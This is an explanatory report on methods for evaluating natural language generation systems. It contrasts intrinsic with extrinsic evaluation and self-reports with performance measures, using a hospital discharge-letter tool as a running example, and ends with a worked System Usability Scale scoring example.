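# Evaluating natural language generation systems with self-reports and performance measures, intrinsically and extrinsically

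## What intrinsic, extrinsic, self-report and performance measures are

A natural language generation (NLG) system is software that produces text for people to read. Some systems start from data, such as a table of wind speeds that they turn into a marine forecast. Others start from an existing text, as in summarisation, or from the previous turns of a conversation. Researchers have defined the field differently. Hastie and Belz (2014), in *A Comparative Evaluation Methodology for NLG in Interactive Systems*, remarked that machine translation and summarisation had once counted as NLG but mostly no longer did. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (Shimorina and Belz, 2021), a form on which researchers record how they ran an evaluation with human participants, lists both, along with data-to-text generation, question answering, dialogue, paraphrasing and image description. The wider list fits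 current practice better because one language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce more of it, can now do all of these tasks.

Evaluations of natural language generation systems can be intrinsic or extrinsic. An intrinsic evaluation assesses the text itself, such as whether it is fluent, accurate and clear. An extrinsic evaluation assesses the text's effect on its readers, such as whether they make better decisions or finish sooner. For either kind, evaluators can use self-reports, which they collect by asking people, or performance measures, which they obtain by counting and timing. The choice between intrinsic and extrinsic evaluation is separate from the choice between self-reports and performance measures, though the two are easy to confuse.

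### The text or its effect

The words *intrinsic* and *extrinsic* distinguish evaluating a text from evaluating its effect. Writers on evaluation usually credit the terms to Karen Sparck Jones and Julia Galliers of the University of Cambridge. *Evaluating natural language processing systems* (Galliers and Sparck Jones, 1993) reviewed how researchers had tested language software and developed a general approach to testing it. A book followed in the mid-1990s. *Coherent Approaches to Evaluation*, a summary of a later talk by Sparck Jones, reproduces the book's definition, in which intrinsic criteria relate to a system's objective and extrinsic criteria relate to its function, meaning its role in the purpose of a larger "set-up". A set-up is the system together with the setting in which people use it.

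Machine translation is the example given with the definition. For the translation program, the quality of the translated text is an intrinsic criterion, and the ease with which human editors can correct that text is an extrinsic one. If the evaluator instead treats the program and the editors together as one translation service, the speed at which the service delivers a finished translation is intrinsic, and the translation's usefulness to, say, a scientist scanning foreign literature is extrinsic. A measurement of time can therefore be intrinsic or extrinsic, depending on what the evaluator counts as the system being tested.

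Later authors mostly base the distinction on what belongs to the software and what is external to it. Belz (2009), in *That's Nice . . . What Can You Do With It?*, defines intrinsic evaluation as assessing the properties of systems in their own right, and extrinsic evaluation as assessing a system's effect on something external to it, such as people's performance at a task. The rest of this report follows that usage, treating the generated text as part of the system and the reader and the reader's work as external to it.

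Some researchers also use "extrinsic" in a narrower sense, as van Miltenburg (2023) points out in *Evaluating NLG systems*. Many NLG systems are chains of modules, in which one module might choose the content and another the wording. These researchers call a test of one module extrinsic when they look at how much the final text improves after they swap that module for another. Such a test need not measure whether the text helps readers in their work, so a claim of "extrinsic gains" may mean only that changing one module improved the final text.

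An extrinsic evaluation can be done without putting the system into daily use. Reiter (2026), in *We Should Evaluate Real-World Impact*, reserves the term impact evaluation for studies that deploy a system and measure changes in key performance indicators (KPIs), the outcomes that an organisation tracks in normal operation. For example, two studies of software that summarises medical consultations are both extrinsic, but only the later one is an impact evaluation. In 2022, Moramarco and colleagues had clinicians listen to mock consultations, with an actor as the patient, and timed them as they corrected the software's summaries. In 2024, Moramarco timed doctors correcting summaries of real consultations during their ordinary work.

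### Asking people or measuring

A self-report measure consists of what people say about a text, a system, or their own experience or success. *Perceived success* is a person's own judgement of whether, or how well, they completed a task. A performance measure records what people did or achieved, such as the time they took, the errors they made or the number of decisions they got right.

Gatt and Portet (2009), in *Text content and task performance*, describe a performance measure that rests on an answer key. The system, BT-45, wrote summaries of about 45 minutes of sensor readings and treatment records from babies in intensive care. Researchers gave 35 doctors and nurses a series of 24 scenarios and asked them to choose clinical actions from a fixed list of 18. Beforehand, a senior nurse and a consultant had marked which actions were appropriate in each scenario, which were inappropriate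 and potentially harmful, and which were neutral. For each participant and scenario the researchers then computed:

score = (share of the appropriate actions chosen) − (share of the inappropriate actions chosen)

The score runs from −1 to 1. Someone who picks every appropriate action and no inappropriate one gets 1, while someone who picks all 18 actions gets 0. The score does not include participants' opinions of the summaries.

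Shimorina and Belz make a related distinction between subjective and objective assessment, which they treat as independent of the quality being assessed. For example, evaluators would normally ask people to rate how friendly a chatbot is, but they could also count words that signal friendliness. Under the datasheet's definition, an assessment is objective only if repeating it on the same output always yields the same score.

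Some measurements describe the text rather than people. An automatic metric is a score that a program computes from the text, such as its overlap with a reference text written by a human. A count of the mistakes in a document also measures the document. Strictly, then, the opposite of self-report is measurement in general, and performance measures are the measurements of what people do.

### The two distinctions crossed

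Suppose a hospital acquires a tool that drafts discharge letters, which tell a patient's family doctor what happened during a hospital stay. A hospital doctor corrects and signs each draft. The hospital could collect any of the following evidence.

| | What people say | What someone counts or times |
|---|---|---|
| **Intrinsic** (the letter) | Doctors rate the clarity of the letter from 1 to 5 | A checker counts the factual errors in the letter against the patient's record |
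| **Extrinsic** (the effect on the work) | Doctors report that "it saved me time" | The hospital works out the minutes actually saved per letter |

Results from the four cells may not agree. A very clear letter may contain the wrong dose, and a doctor who is glad to no longer have to type may overestimate the time saved.

The error count in the table is usually more objective than a clarity rating, but somebody still has to decide what an error is. If the draft calls a patient "stable" and the record shows one bad night, two checkers may well disagree about whether that is an error. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, points out that even grammatical correctness may depend on the evaluator's dialect and the style of the text. A human error count will therefore seldom pass the datasheet's strict test for objectivity.

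The minutes saved are a difference between two times, so the hospital needs a baseline, which is whatever evaluators compare the system with. The baseline could be letters that doctors write from scratch or letters from an older template program, and the number of minutes saved will depend on which one they choose. Sparck Jones (1994), in *Towards Better NLP System Evaluation*, used "baseline" only for rock-bottom performance, such as word-for-word translation, and called the best current performance a "benchmark". Many authors now use "baseline" for either.

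### Why "self-report" does not mean "intrinsic"

Most evaluations with human participants ask them to rate the quality of a text, so it is easy to confuse asking people for their opinions with judging the text. The doctor's remark "it saved me time" is an opinion about the doctor's working day, and it could be true even if the letter were ugly, repetitive and full of needless detail.

Gatt and Krahmer's *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017) describes the evaluation of BT-Nurse, a successor to BT-45 that summarised patient data from a twelve-hour nursing shift. Its developers tested it on the ward with live data, where ethical considerations ruled out a decision experiment like BT-45's. Instead, they asked for judgements of whether the summaries were understandable and accurate, and of their perceived clinical utility. Gatt and Krahmer class understandability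 and accuracy as intrinsic criteria and perceived utility as an extrinsic one, although all of the evidence was opinion. Favourable ratings of utility would not show that care improved, but they would at least be opinions about the summaries' value for care, which ratings of accuracy are not.

An intrinsic evaluation can also use performance measures, and an extrinsic one can rely partly on self-reports. Sparck Jones described two evaluations of PlanS, an imaginary program that teaches house design to architecture students. The first treats the program and its students together as the system being evaluated, and measures how quickly the students learn to produce acceptable designs. She calls this evaluation intrinsic because fast learning is the purpose of that whole system. If the system were defined as the software alone, learning time would be an extrinsic measure. The second evaluation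 tests whether typing questions in ordinary English stimulates the students' thinking better than a menu would. She calls it extrinsic, and part of its evidence is a questionnaire in which students rate each interface as positive, neutral or negative for ease of expression and clarity.

### Four types of measure, and what they stand for

Hastie and Belz further divide intrinsic and extrinsic measures into two types each. The intrinsic types are *output quality* measures, which assess the text, and *user like* measures, which capture how people respond to the system. The extrinsic types are *user task success*, which measures whether people manage what they are trying to do with the system, and *system purpose success*, which measures whether the system achieves what it exists for. In the discharge-letter example, the user task succeeds if the doctor finishes an accurate letter quickly. If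 the hospital bought the tool so that family doctors would get usable information sooner, system purpose success depends on whether they do.

The GIVE-2 research competition provides examples of these types of measure. Players hunted for treasure in a virtual 3D world while an NLG system gave them instructions in real time. The organisers logged the percentage of games in which the player found the treasure, the seconds it took, the distance covered and the number of objects handled. Hastie and Belz class measures like these as user task success. The organisers also recorded the average number of words per instruction, but Hastie and Belz doubt that this is an output quality measure, because it is unclear whether longer or shorter instructions are better. In an exit questionnaire, players gave 22 ratings, from the clarity and readability of the instructions to how enjoyable the game was.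 Hastie and Belz treat these ratings as user like measures, but concede that some are really about the quality of the instructions.

Extrinsic evaluations can use self-reports too. According to Hastie and Belz, assessing system purpose success tends to involve asking users whether they feel the system accomplishes its purpose, alongside quantitative measures.

They also distinguish a measure from the quality it stands for. Designers of evaluations talk about usability, user satisfaction or dialogue performance, but no measure inherently belongs to any of these. For example, the percentage of users who play a game to the end is a task success measure for any system, but the designer has to decide whether it is good evidence of usability and defend that decision. An evaluator assessing the performance of a dialogue system might break that goal down into dialogue quality, user satisfaction and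 usability, then choose output quality measures to represent dialogue quality, questionnaire items to represent satisfaction, and task success measures to represent usability. Another evaluator could reasonably break it down differently.

Sparck Jones had made much the same separation but added a level. A criterion such as translation quality needs a measure, such as the proportion of sentences an editor has to change, and the measure needs a method, such as a rule for picking the texts. For the discharge letters, clarity is the criterion, the mean rating on a five-point scale is the measure, and the choice of which doctors rate which letters is part of the method. Two hospitals can both report "clarity" but mean different things by it and use different measures and methods.

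A proxy measure is one that evaluators use because the outcome they care about is too expensive to observe. Automatic metrics are openly presented as proxies. For example, the U in BLEU, a widely used score for overlap with reference texts, stands for "understudy". Belz argues that human quality ratings are also proxies, even though researchers commonly treat them as the standard for testing the metrics.

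### Three kinds of self-report

A questionnaire for the discharge-letter tool might contain the items "I enjoyed using the tool", "the letter was clear" and "the tool saved me time". The first describes a feeling, the second is a judgement of the text, and the third is an estimate of the respondent's own performance, as are "I found what I needed" and "I made the right decision". Averaging the answers into a single satisfaction score would mix these different things, even though respondents tick the same row of boxes for each.

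A self-report can be checked directly against a clock or an answer key only if it estimates the person's own performance. If a doctor says that the tool saves five minutes a letter and the hospital's logs show two, the doctor was wrong by three minutes, because both figures are for the same quantity. A report of enjoyment cannot be checked this way. If a doctor reports enjoying the tool and then stops using it, the change is worth investigating, but it does not prove that the report was false.

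Clarity ratings can be partly checked. Evaluators can test whether readers understood a letter, and poor results would cast doubt on high clarity ratings. They wouldn't prove the ratings wrong, though, since readers may fail on a clear letter because they were in a hurry or did not know the medicine. Accuracy ratings can be checked more directly, by comparing the letter with the patient record. But the comparison produces a list of errors, and a rating of "4 out of 5 for accuracy" does not correspond to any particular number of them.

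How well a self-report can be checked depends on the question's wording. Evaluators can check "I spent less than five minutes on this letter" against a log, but "The tool was useful" is so vague that hardly any log could show it to be false. Evaluators who want to compare self-reports with performance later need to ask about something they can also measure.

Researchers sometimes keep these kinds of measure apart. Hastie and Belz report that one study in the CLASSiC project on spoken dialogue systems found improvements in both perceived task success and user satisfaction, and they count only satisfaction as a user like measure. According to Gatt and Krahmer, researchers evaluated SkillSum, a system that wrote feedback reports on people's literacy assessments, by measuring how much users' self-assessments of their literacy improved after they read the feedback, compared with control texts.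 These self-assessments are an extrinsic self-report measure, and they can be checked against the users' assessment results.

### Cases on which authors disagree

Satisfaction is the measure that is most often hard to classify as intrinsic or extrinsic. Hastie and Belz class it as intrinsic, while another survey, *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020), classes asking people to rate a dialogue system they have talked to as extrinsic. A satisfaction rating can be seen as intrinsic because it judges the system, as a fluency rating does, but more broadly. But a user's satisfaction is also an effect the system has on the world outside it, and for a commercial chatbot, producing that effect may be the main purpose.

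In human-computer interaction, the standard ISO 9241-11 describes usability in terms of three outcomes of use: effectiveness (how accurately and completely users reach their goals), efficiency (the resources they spend doing so) and satisfaction, all for specified users in a specified context. Sparck Jones's 1994 list of effectiveness, efficiency and "acceptability (to humans)" is very similar. Evaluators typically measure effectiveness and efficiency through performance, and satisfaction through questionnaires. Someone trained in human-computer interaction may therefore be surprised to find satisfaction grouped with grammaticality, rather than with the effects of using a system.

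One way to decide whether a user's rating is an extrinsic measure is to consider the system's purpose. Hastie and Belz allow that if entertainment were the purpose of GIVE-2, some of its questionnaire ratings could count as system purpose success. Gatt and Krahmer reason similarly about JAPE, a program that generated punning riddles. Researchers showed riddles to 120 children aged 8 to 11 and asked whether each one was a joke and how funny it was. Gatt and Krahmer treat whether a riddle is recognisably a joke as a question about the text, but they call funniness extrinsic because a joke is supposed to be funny. By this reasoning, a doctor's enjoyment of the discharge-letter tool is incidental unless the hospital bought the tool to make the job more bearable. An evaluator who reports satisfaction would do well to say what the system is for and whether pleasing its users is part of that purpose.

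The phrase "intrinsic task-based" is harder to classify, since most authors use "task-based" almost as a synonym for extrinsic. It comes from *Intrinsic Task-based Evaluation for Referring Expression Generation* (Chen, Same and van Deemter, 2024). Referring expression generation is the part of NLG that decides how to mention a person or thing, such as whether to write "AWH Engineering College" or "the school". An earlier study had relied on ratings alone, and its participants could barely tell the output of advanced neural models from that of a simple rule-based one. Chen and colleagues suspected that the method was not sensitive enough. They gave 128 participants short texts, some with expressions from four models and some with the original human wording. The participants rated each text for clarity, grammaticality and coherence. In two further tasks, they said whether an expression such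 as "the school" referred to the college (yes, maybe or no), and suggested a better alternative wherever they saw room for one.

Chen and colleagues call this intrinsic to distinguish it from the real-world tasks usually used in task-based evaluation. The label fits their design, which collects judgements of the text. The question named the referent, and participants judged whether the expression fitted it. A "no" counted against the expression, and a careless participant who answered "yes" throughout would have given every model a perfect score. In a more conventional experiment, such as the one in the REG'08 competition that Belz describes, participants had to identify the intended referent themselves, and the researchers recorded their speed and accuracy.

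A check of comprehension can be intrinsic, though one could reasonably object that understanding an expression is already an effect on the reader. If that effect were enough to make a check extrinsic, even a plain clarity rating would be extrinsic, because clarity always depends on a reader.

The rewriting task shows that the activity alone doesn't determine whether an evaluation is intrinsic or extrinsic. Chen and colleagues note that an earlier evaluation of a weather-forecast generator similarly used experts' corrections to the machine's wording, and that evaluation counts as extrinsic. The labels most likely differ because the forecast generator was a practical system whose output experts had to make fit for use, whereas the online participants had no use for the texts beyond the experiment.

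## Choosing a measure that fits the claim

Choosing a measure is easiest when the evaluator first writes down the claim that the evaluation should support. The hospital with the discharge-letter tool needs different evidence depending on whether it wants to claim that the letters are accurate, that doctors like the tool, that it helps them finish a correct letter sooner, or that family doctors now get usable information earlier.

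People who design educational tests have long worked this way. *The Computational Assessment Stack* (2026) credits evidence-centred design (Mislevy and colleagues, 2003) and Kane's validity framework (1992), which both connect a claim to the evidence for it and to the reasons for accepting that evidence. Even accurate data can be poor evidence for a claim. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) attributes this problem to using observations made for one purpose as evidence for a different claim. Suppose the hospital's software logs how long each letter stays open on screen, so that auditors can see who viewed a patient's data. Those logs are a poor measure of writing time, because a doctor may leave a letter open during a phone call.

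### Four claims and the evidence each needs

"The letters are accurate" is a claim that the text has a property, and intrinsic evidence is enough to support it. Van Miltenburg and Lin (2025) note in *Natural Language Generation* that studies of such properties resemble ordinary experiments in linguistics. The evaluator has to name the property and pick a measure that captures it, which researchers often don't do. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, checked 50 papers by hand and found 183 mentions of automatic metrics. The papers stated which quality the metric was supposed to measure in only 21–36% of those mentions.

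*Evaluation and Assessment as Complementary Frameworks* (Antoine, 2026) gives the example of ROUGE, a score for word overlap with a reference text. Its designer built it for short news summaries that stayed close to the reference wording, but researchers now also report it as evidence of factual correctness. If a discharge letter lost the "not" from "do not take with aspirin", its ROUGE score would barely fall.

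"Doctors like the tool" is a claim about opinions, so the evaluator has to ask doctors. To study how a system is used in context, van Miltenburg and Lin suggest methods from human-computer interaction, such as workplace interviews, usability surveys and think-aloud tasks, in which people voice their thoughts as they work. "Doctors would use it" is a prediction. A questionnaire can establish what doctors intend to do, but only usage records can show what they do. If the hospital makes the tool compulsory, even those records reveal little about whether doctors like it. Gkatzia and Mahamood (2015), in *A Snapshot of NLG Evaluation Practices 2005 - 2014*, point out that people will not use a system they dislike, but that people who like a system do not necessarily succeed with it.

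To support the claim "The tool helps doctors finish a correct letter sooner", the hospital needs a performance measure and a baseline. Reiter (2022), in *We need more extrinsic (task) evaluation!*, tests decision-support systems by whether using them leads to better decisions. The hospital would have to measure both time and errors, since doctors could finish sooner just by checking less. It could use mock cases, as Moramarco and colleagues did in 2022, but then it should limit the claim to mock cases.

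"Family doctors now get usable information earlier because of the tool" is a claim that deployment changed an outcome. It needs measurements from real use and a comparison that estimates what would have happened without the tool. The outcome measured must also be the one claimed. In Moramarco's 2024 study, doctors corrected the software's summaries 9% faster than they had written their own. This result supports a claim about time but doesn't settle whether the tool is cost-effective, and Reiter comments that such a small saving may not make it so.

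### A claim that outruns its evidence

Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, describes a study in which Bean and colleagues tested how well language models answer health queries. The models did well when the researchers gave them a written medical scenario and when they conversed with another language model that played the user. They did much worse with human users, who often explained themselves in a confused way.

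A developer with only the first two results could truthfully say that the models handle written medical scenarios. Those results wouldn't show that the models help people decide what to do about their symptoms, because that also depends on what people think to mention and how they interpret the answer. Even the test with human users relied on scenarios, and Reiter would ideally want evidence from real patients asking about their own health.

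The developer could collect more evidence for the claim or narrow it. Narrowing it requires no new evidence, but may leave a claim that no buyer cares about.

### When to ask and when to measure

Self-reports are the right evidence for some claims, although evaluators often treat them as a convenient substitute for measuring. Enjoyment, comfort and workload, in the sense of how demanding a task felt, are all experiences. If the hospital bought the tool to make paperwork less draining, it has to ask doctors whether it does. *Assessing Quality of Experience in Natural Language Generation of German Text* (2026) goes further and argues that the success of NLG systems ultimately depends on the quality of the experience they give users. The paper therefore derives its quality criteria from users' ratings instead of fixing them in advance. The argument is convincing for a system that writes bedtime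 stories but much less so for one that writes discharge letters, since a patient could be happy with a letter that contains the wrong dose.

Trust can call for either a self-report or a performance measure. The hospital can measure trust as an attitude by asking doctors how much they trust the drafts. To test their behaviour, and see whether they rely on the drafts when they should, it could plant errors in practice drafts and count how many the doctors correct. High trust ratings together with many missed errors would be a reason to worry that doctors trust the drafts too much.

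Claims about safety, money and decisions need performance measures because the people involved often cannot see the outcome. A doctor who overlooks a wrong dose will not report it, and no single doctor sees what the tool costs the hospital. Users can also be wrong about whether a tool speeds them up. Reiter (2025), in *More on evaluating impact*, cites a trial in which 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they used AI assistants, although they thought the assistants were helpful. Coding assistants have changed a great deal since then, so the 19% is out of date, but the trial still shows that users can make this mistake.

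Some claims need both self-reports and performance measures. If doctors are free to ignore the tool, a time saving will last only as long as they are willing to use it. Doctors might also write letters faster but end the day more tired, which the hospital would miss if it only timed them. In other cases, a measurement can verify a self-report. In the trial of STOP, a system that wrote personalised letters encouraging people to quit smoking, researchers asked participants after six months whether they had stopped, then tested their saliva for traces of nicotine.

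### The case for intrinsic evaluation

Human evaluation can be expensive and slow. According to Gkatzia and Mahamood, the STOP evaluation cost £75,000 and took 20 months, while those of SkillSum and BT-45 cost about £20,000 over six months. A team that changes its system every week cannot run such a study for each version. *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text* (van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues, 2019) calls human evaluation the gold standard for overall quality but advises against using it at every step of development. It accepts automatic metrics as a cheap, quick and repeatable way to approximate text quality. Developers can also run several systems on the same test cases, whereas in real-world studies different systems usually have different users.

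Intrinsic evaluation can also help developers decide what to fix. If the discharge-letter tool saves no time, the timings alone won't show why. A list of errors might show that the drafts keep omitting follow-up appointments, which a developer can work on. However, *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), a study of practitioners who build products on language models, found that they could collect evaluation results but could not turn them into improvements. They could not tell whether a failure came from the instructions given to the model, the component that retrieves documents for it, or the model itself. Developers therefore also need a way to trace each error to its source.

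Rare but serious errors provide a further argument. A medical system that gives good output in 99.9% of cases and harmful output in 0.1% is unacceptable, as Reiter argues, but its average performance would look excellent. Suppose one letter in 1,000 is harmful and the errors are independent of each other. The chance of finding at least one harmful letter in a sample of *n* is then:

chance = 1 − 0.999ⁿ

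A trial with 500 letters would have only a 39% chance of including a harmful one. Even if it did include one, the average time saved would barely change. To have a 95% chance of finding one, the hospital would need about 3,000 letters and checkers who recognised the error. Checkers can read that many letters without sending any to patients, and they can concentrate on risky cases, such as patients who take many medicines. Even so, Reiter expects safety evaluation to require monitoring of deployed systems as well, because developers cannot predict every unusual case.

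The hospital can also use intrinsic evaluation to screen the tool before anyone depends on it. If checkers find wrong doses in a small sample of drafts, the hospital can reject the tool without a trial. Good results are less decisive, because an accurate letter may still take longer to correct than to write.

### The case against relying on it

Improving one quality of a text does not necessarily make the text more useful. Qualities can conflict. For example, a short summary that has to cover a lot of data becomes harder to read with each added fact. Van der Lee and colleagues also point out that if two texts are both fluent enough, they may get their message across equally well even though one is more fluent. A rise in fluency from 4.2 to 4.6 out of 5 may therefore make no difference to readers. This problem has grown as systems have improved. Texts from language models are almost always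 fluent and readable, so Reiter considers it less useful to evaluate readability than to look for inaccuracies, omissions and content that does not suit the context.

Intrinsic scores are also better suited to ranking systems than to deciding whether to use one. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* distinguishes selecting the best model from characterising how good that model is, and finds that current evaluation techniques concentrate on selection. A hospital may know that tool A makes fewer errors than tool B without knowing whether doctors would be better off with neither. Someone who assesses AI systems for part of the UK's National Health Service told Reiter that the lack of proper effectiveness studies was a major barrier to deploying these systems.

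The same gap weakens claims about productivity. *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (2025) reviewed 84 papers on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Technical metrics appeared in 83% of the assessments, and human-centred and economic measures in 30% each. Few of the studies therefore appear to have collected the evidence needed to support the claimed productivity gains, though this does not prove that the claims are false.

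Another complaint, which Reiter makes in *Future of NLG evaluation*, is that benchmark scores quickly become obsolete as new models appear, while insights from interviews or error analysis may remain valid for longer. This is a better argument for qualitative work than for trials, because a trial that takes 20 months may report on a model that its developer has already replaced.

### The objection that extrinsic results do not travel

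An extrinsic result comes from one task, one group of users and one way of working. A tool that saves four minutes a letter in cardiology may save none in paediatrics, or in a hospital whose doctors dictate their letters. Intrinsic methods can be independent of the domain, which Gkatzia and Mahamood consider one of their advantages because it allows comparisons. Task-based studies have also often been narrow in design. *Is Summary Useful or Not?* (2023) criticises earlier ones on text summaries for using only one extrinsic method or too few participants.

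A system's usefulness varies with the setting. Reiter thinks coding assistants probably help with some tasks and some programmers but not others, and that only studies of their impact can establish which. A fluency score that stays the same in every setting would not show this variation.

The importance of an intrinsic criterion also depends on what the system is for. Van der Lee and colleagues note that coherence matters in a weather report but would not have been an important criterion for PARRY, a 1971 chatbot that simulated the speech of a person with paranoid schizophrenia.

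Researchers can make extrinsic results more general by testing more texts and systems. *Is Summary Useful or Not?* assembled 400 source texts, 400 human summaries and 3,200 summaries from eight systems to test usefulness systematically. A single hospital may not need general results, since it wants to know about its own doctors. Limited generality is a more serious problem for a vendor who wants to quote that hospital's results to others. An honest claim would name the setting, as in "saved cardiologists at this hospital four minutes a letter".

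### What researchers choose

Gkatzia and Mahamood collected 79 papers, published from 2005 onwards, that described complete NLG systems. Two annotators classified the evaluations using Hastie and Belz's four types of measure. Of the 79 papers, 59 (74.7%) reported only intrinsic evaluation, 12 (15.2%) only extrinsic and 8 (10.1%) both. Many papers used more than one type of measure, which gave 110 uses: 50 of user like measures, 42 of output quality, 13 of user task success and 5 of system purpose success.

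Extrinsic evaluation later seemed to become even rarer. Van der Lee and colleagues found it in only 3 of 89 papers from two 2018 conferences, compared with a quarter of the papers in Gkatzia and Mahamood's earlier survey. The samples differ, however, because the earlier survey left out papers on single components. Van der Lee and colleagues suggest that researchers had turned to smaller tasks with no particular user in mind, for which intrinsic evaluation may be enough. Part of the drop may therefore reflect a change in what researchers were building.

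Reiter looked for impact evaluations in the ACL Anthology, an online archive of research on language technology. He began with the 122 papers in the industry track of a large 2024 conference. Ten of them had impact data, and he used those ten to choose keywords such as "A/B test" and "deployed". In March 2025 he searched the titles and abstracts of all 105,850 papers in the archive. The keywords matched 537 papers, of which 41 contained quantitative impact data. Four industry papers that the keywords had missed brought the total to 45, or 0.04% of the archive.

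The true share is probably higher, because the keywords missed four of the original ten. Correcting for that alone gives about 0.06%. Reiter's best estimate is 0.1%, with a range of 0.05% to 0.2%. Only 14 of the 45 papers gave the impact study at least half a page and a figure or table.

The search covered only one research community's papers, so it does not show how common impact evaluation is overall, since medical journals also publish trials of language systems. Several people from companies told Reiter that they run impact evaluations but cannot publish them for commercial reasons, and he adds that companies are especially reluctant to publish negative results.

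Another survey, *Never Truly Out of Fashion* (Schmidtová, Mahamood and Dušek, 2026), searched 24,291 papers on text generation from 1952 to 2025 for keywords and found that 57.8% used only automatic evaluation. The share with some human evaluation has stayed between 34% and 42% every year since 2018. Among papers with human evaluation, the share using rating scales rose from 13.8% in 2015 to 28.7% in 2025. Post-editing, in which people correct the system's text, is the survey's closest category to a work task, and it fell from a peak of 28.6% around 2014–2015 to 6.1% in 2025. The survey has no category for decisions or task success, so its steady figure for human evaluation does not show whether extrinsic evaluation has declined.

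Yang and colleagues report a different trend. They used language models to extract information from 3,334 papers published between 2020 and 2025, and found that human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% of papers, while 46% of the 2025 papers used language models as judges. Some of the difference in levels probably comes from the choice of papers. Machine translation, where human evaluation is less common, makes up over half of Schmidtová and colleagues' collection but a quarter of Yang and colleagues'. The trends also differ less than they appear to, since Yang and colleagues found a significant fall only in 2025 in their adjusted analysis.

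Reiter says impact evaluation is so rare partly because many researchers have never learned how to do it. It takes time and money, and often needs a partner organisation that can deploy the system, which may be why 71% of the papers he found came from industry tracks. He also blames a research culture, strongly influenced by machine learning, in which evaluation means running several systems on the same test set. He had argued in his 2022 article that expense cannot be the whole explanation, because extrinsic studies were just as expensive twenty years earlier, when a much smaller field did more of them. He noted that their decline after 2003 coincided with the arrival of BLEU and ROUGE, though he said this might be chance.

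Reiter expects an impact evaluation, at least some of the time, from papers that propose a system for real-world use. He exempts work on theory, the fundamentals of modelling and cognitive science, along with speculative papers, position papers and work in progress. These exemptions fit the approach of starting from the claim, since a paper that claims no practical benefits does not need to measure them.

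### The minimum evidence for each claim

For the discharge-letter tool, the minimum evidence would be roughly as follows.

| Claim | Minimum evidence | Not enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| The letters are accurate | Checkers compare a sample of letters with patient records and count errors of a defined kind | Word overlap with reference letters |
| Doctors like the tool, or find the work less tiring | Ratings from doctors who have used it for realistic work | Ratings of the letters by people who never used the tool |
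| Doctors would use it | Stated intentions from doctors who have tried it, reported as a forecast; usage records once they have a free choice | High ratings for clarity |
| It helps doctors finish correct letters sooner | Time and errors on realistic cases, with the tool and with a baseline | Doctors' estimates of the time saved |
| Deploying it gets usable information to family doctors earlier | Arrival times and checks of usability in real use, with a comparison that estimates what would have happened otherwise | Faster writing in a test with mock cases |
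| It saves the hospital money | Measured savings in real use, minus the costs of buying, running and checking the tool | Minutes saved per letter |
| It is safe enough to use | A targeted search for harmful errors before use, a test of whether doctors catch them, and monitoring afterwards | A good average score, or high trust ratings |

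## Collecting ratings and other self-reports

The ratings the hospital collects for its discharge-letter tool will depend on whom it asks, how it words the questions, what form of answer it allows and when it asks.

### Who answers

Doctors who use the tool can best judge what it is like to work with, because they know what a discharge letter is for and lose time if a draft is bad. However, there may be few of them, and some will have formed an opinion of the tool before trying it. Outside experts, such as pharmacists, can judge whether the content of a letter is right but not whether the tool suits a busy ward. Paid raters, recruited through websites such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, are quick and plentiful. They can judge whether a sentence is readable, but a bad letter does not affect them, and they usually cannot recognise a wrong dose.

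*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) covers 284 recent conference papers in which people evaluated longer generated texts. Of the papers that described their raters, half used people described as experts, 31% used students and 13% used the papers' own authors. Authors are a poor choice because they have a stake in the result and may recognise their own system's output.

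Among papers that gave the number of raters, the median was three, and the median number of texts or other items they judged was 170. None of the 284 papers used a power analysis, which calculates how many observations a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. If three doctors rate 500 more letters, the hospital will know those three doctors' opinions more precisely but still won't know whether their colleagues agree.

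Readers of an evaluation often cannot find out who the raters were. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 rating and labelling tasks from 1,603 papers. The papers frequently reported the annotators' recruitment and expertise, but often left out their training, language proficiency, pay and level of agreement, especially when the study evaluated a model's output.

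### What to ask, and in what form

Suppose the hospital wants to compare drafts from two versions of the tool. It could ask doctors to rate their agreement with "this letter is clear" from 1 to 5. This is quick and gives each version a score, but one doctor's 4 may be another's 3. It could instead show both drafts side by side and ask which is clearer. Each doctor then applies the same standard to both, although the better draft may still be poor. It could also ask doctors to mark every statement that the patient's record does not support. That takes longest and requires medical knowledge, but it gives the developer a list of things to fix.

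In Mei and colleagues' sample, 26% of papers used yes-or-no judgements, 22% pairwise comparisons, 22% agreement scales and 21% numeric scales, and some papers used several. Reiter sees a shift towards asking knowledgeable people to mark specific problems, because rating scales seem to work less well on the errors and omissions in fluent text.

### The System Usability Scale

A hospital that wants a general opinion of the tool can use the System Usability Scale (SUS), a ten-statement questionnaire that John Brooke developed at the computer company Digital Equipment in 1986. In *SUS*, Brooke (1995) describes how 20 colleagues rated two programs, one very easy to use and one almost impossible, against 50 candidate statements. Brooke kept the ten that drew the most extreme responses. Half are favourable and half unfavourable, so that respondents have to read each one instead of ticking the same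 box throughout.

Respondents answer from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For the favourable, odd-numbered statements, the evaluator subtracts 1 from the answer. For the unfavourable, even-numbered ones, the evaluator subtracts the answer from 5. Each statement then contributes 0 to 4 points, and multiplying the total by 2.5 gives a score from 0 to 100. Here is an invented response from one doctor, with the statements shortened:

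| Statement | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Would like to use it frequently | 4 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| 2. Unnecessarily complex | 2 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| 3. Easy to use | 4 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| 4. Would need technical support | 1 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| 5. Functions well integrated | 3 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| 6. Too much inconsistency | 3 | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| 7. Most people would learn it quickly | 5 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| 8. Very cumbersome | 2 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
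| 9. Felt confident using it | 3 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| 10. Had to learn a lot first | 2 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| **Total** | | **29** |

SUS score = 29 × 2.5 = 72.5

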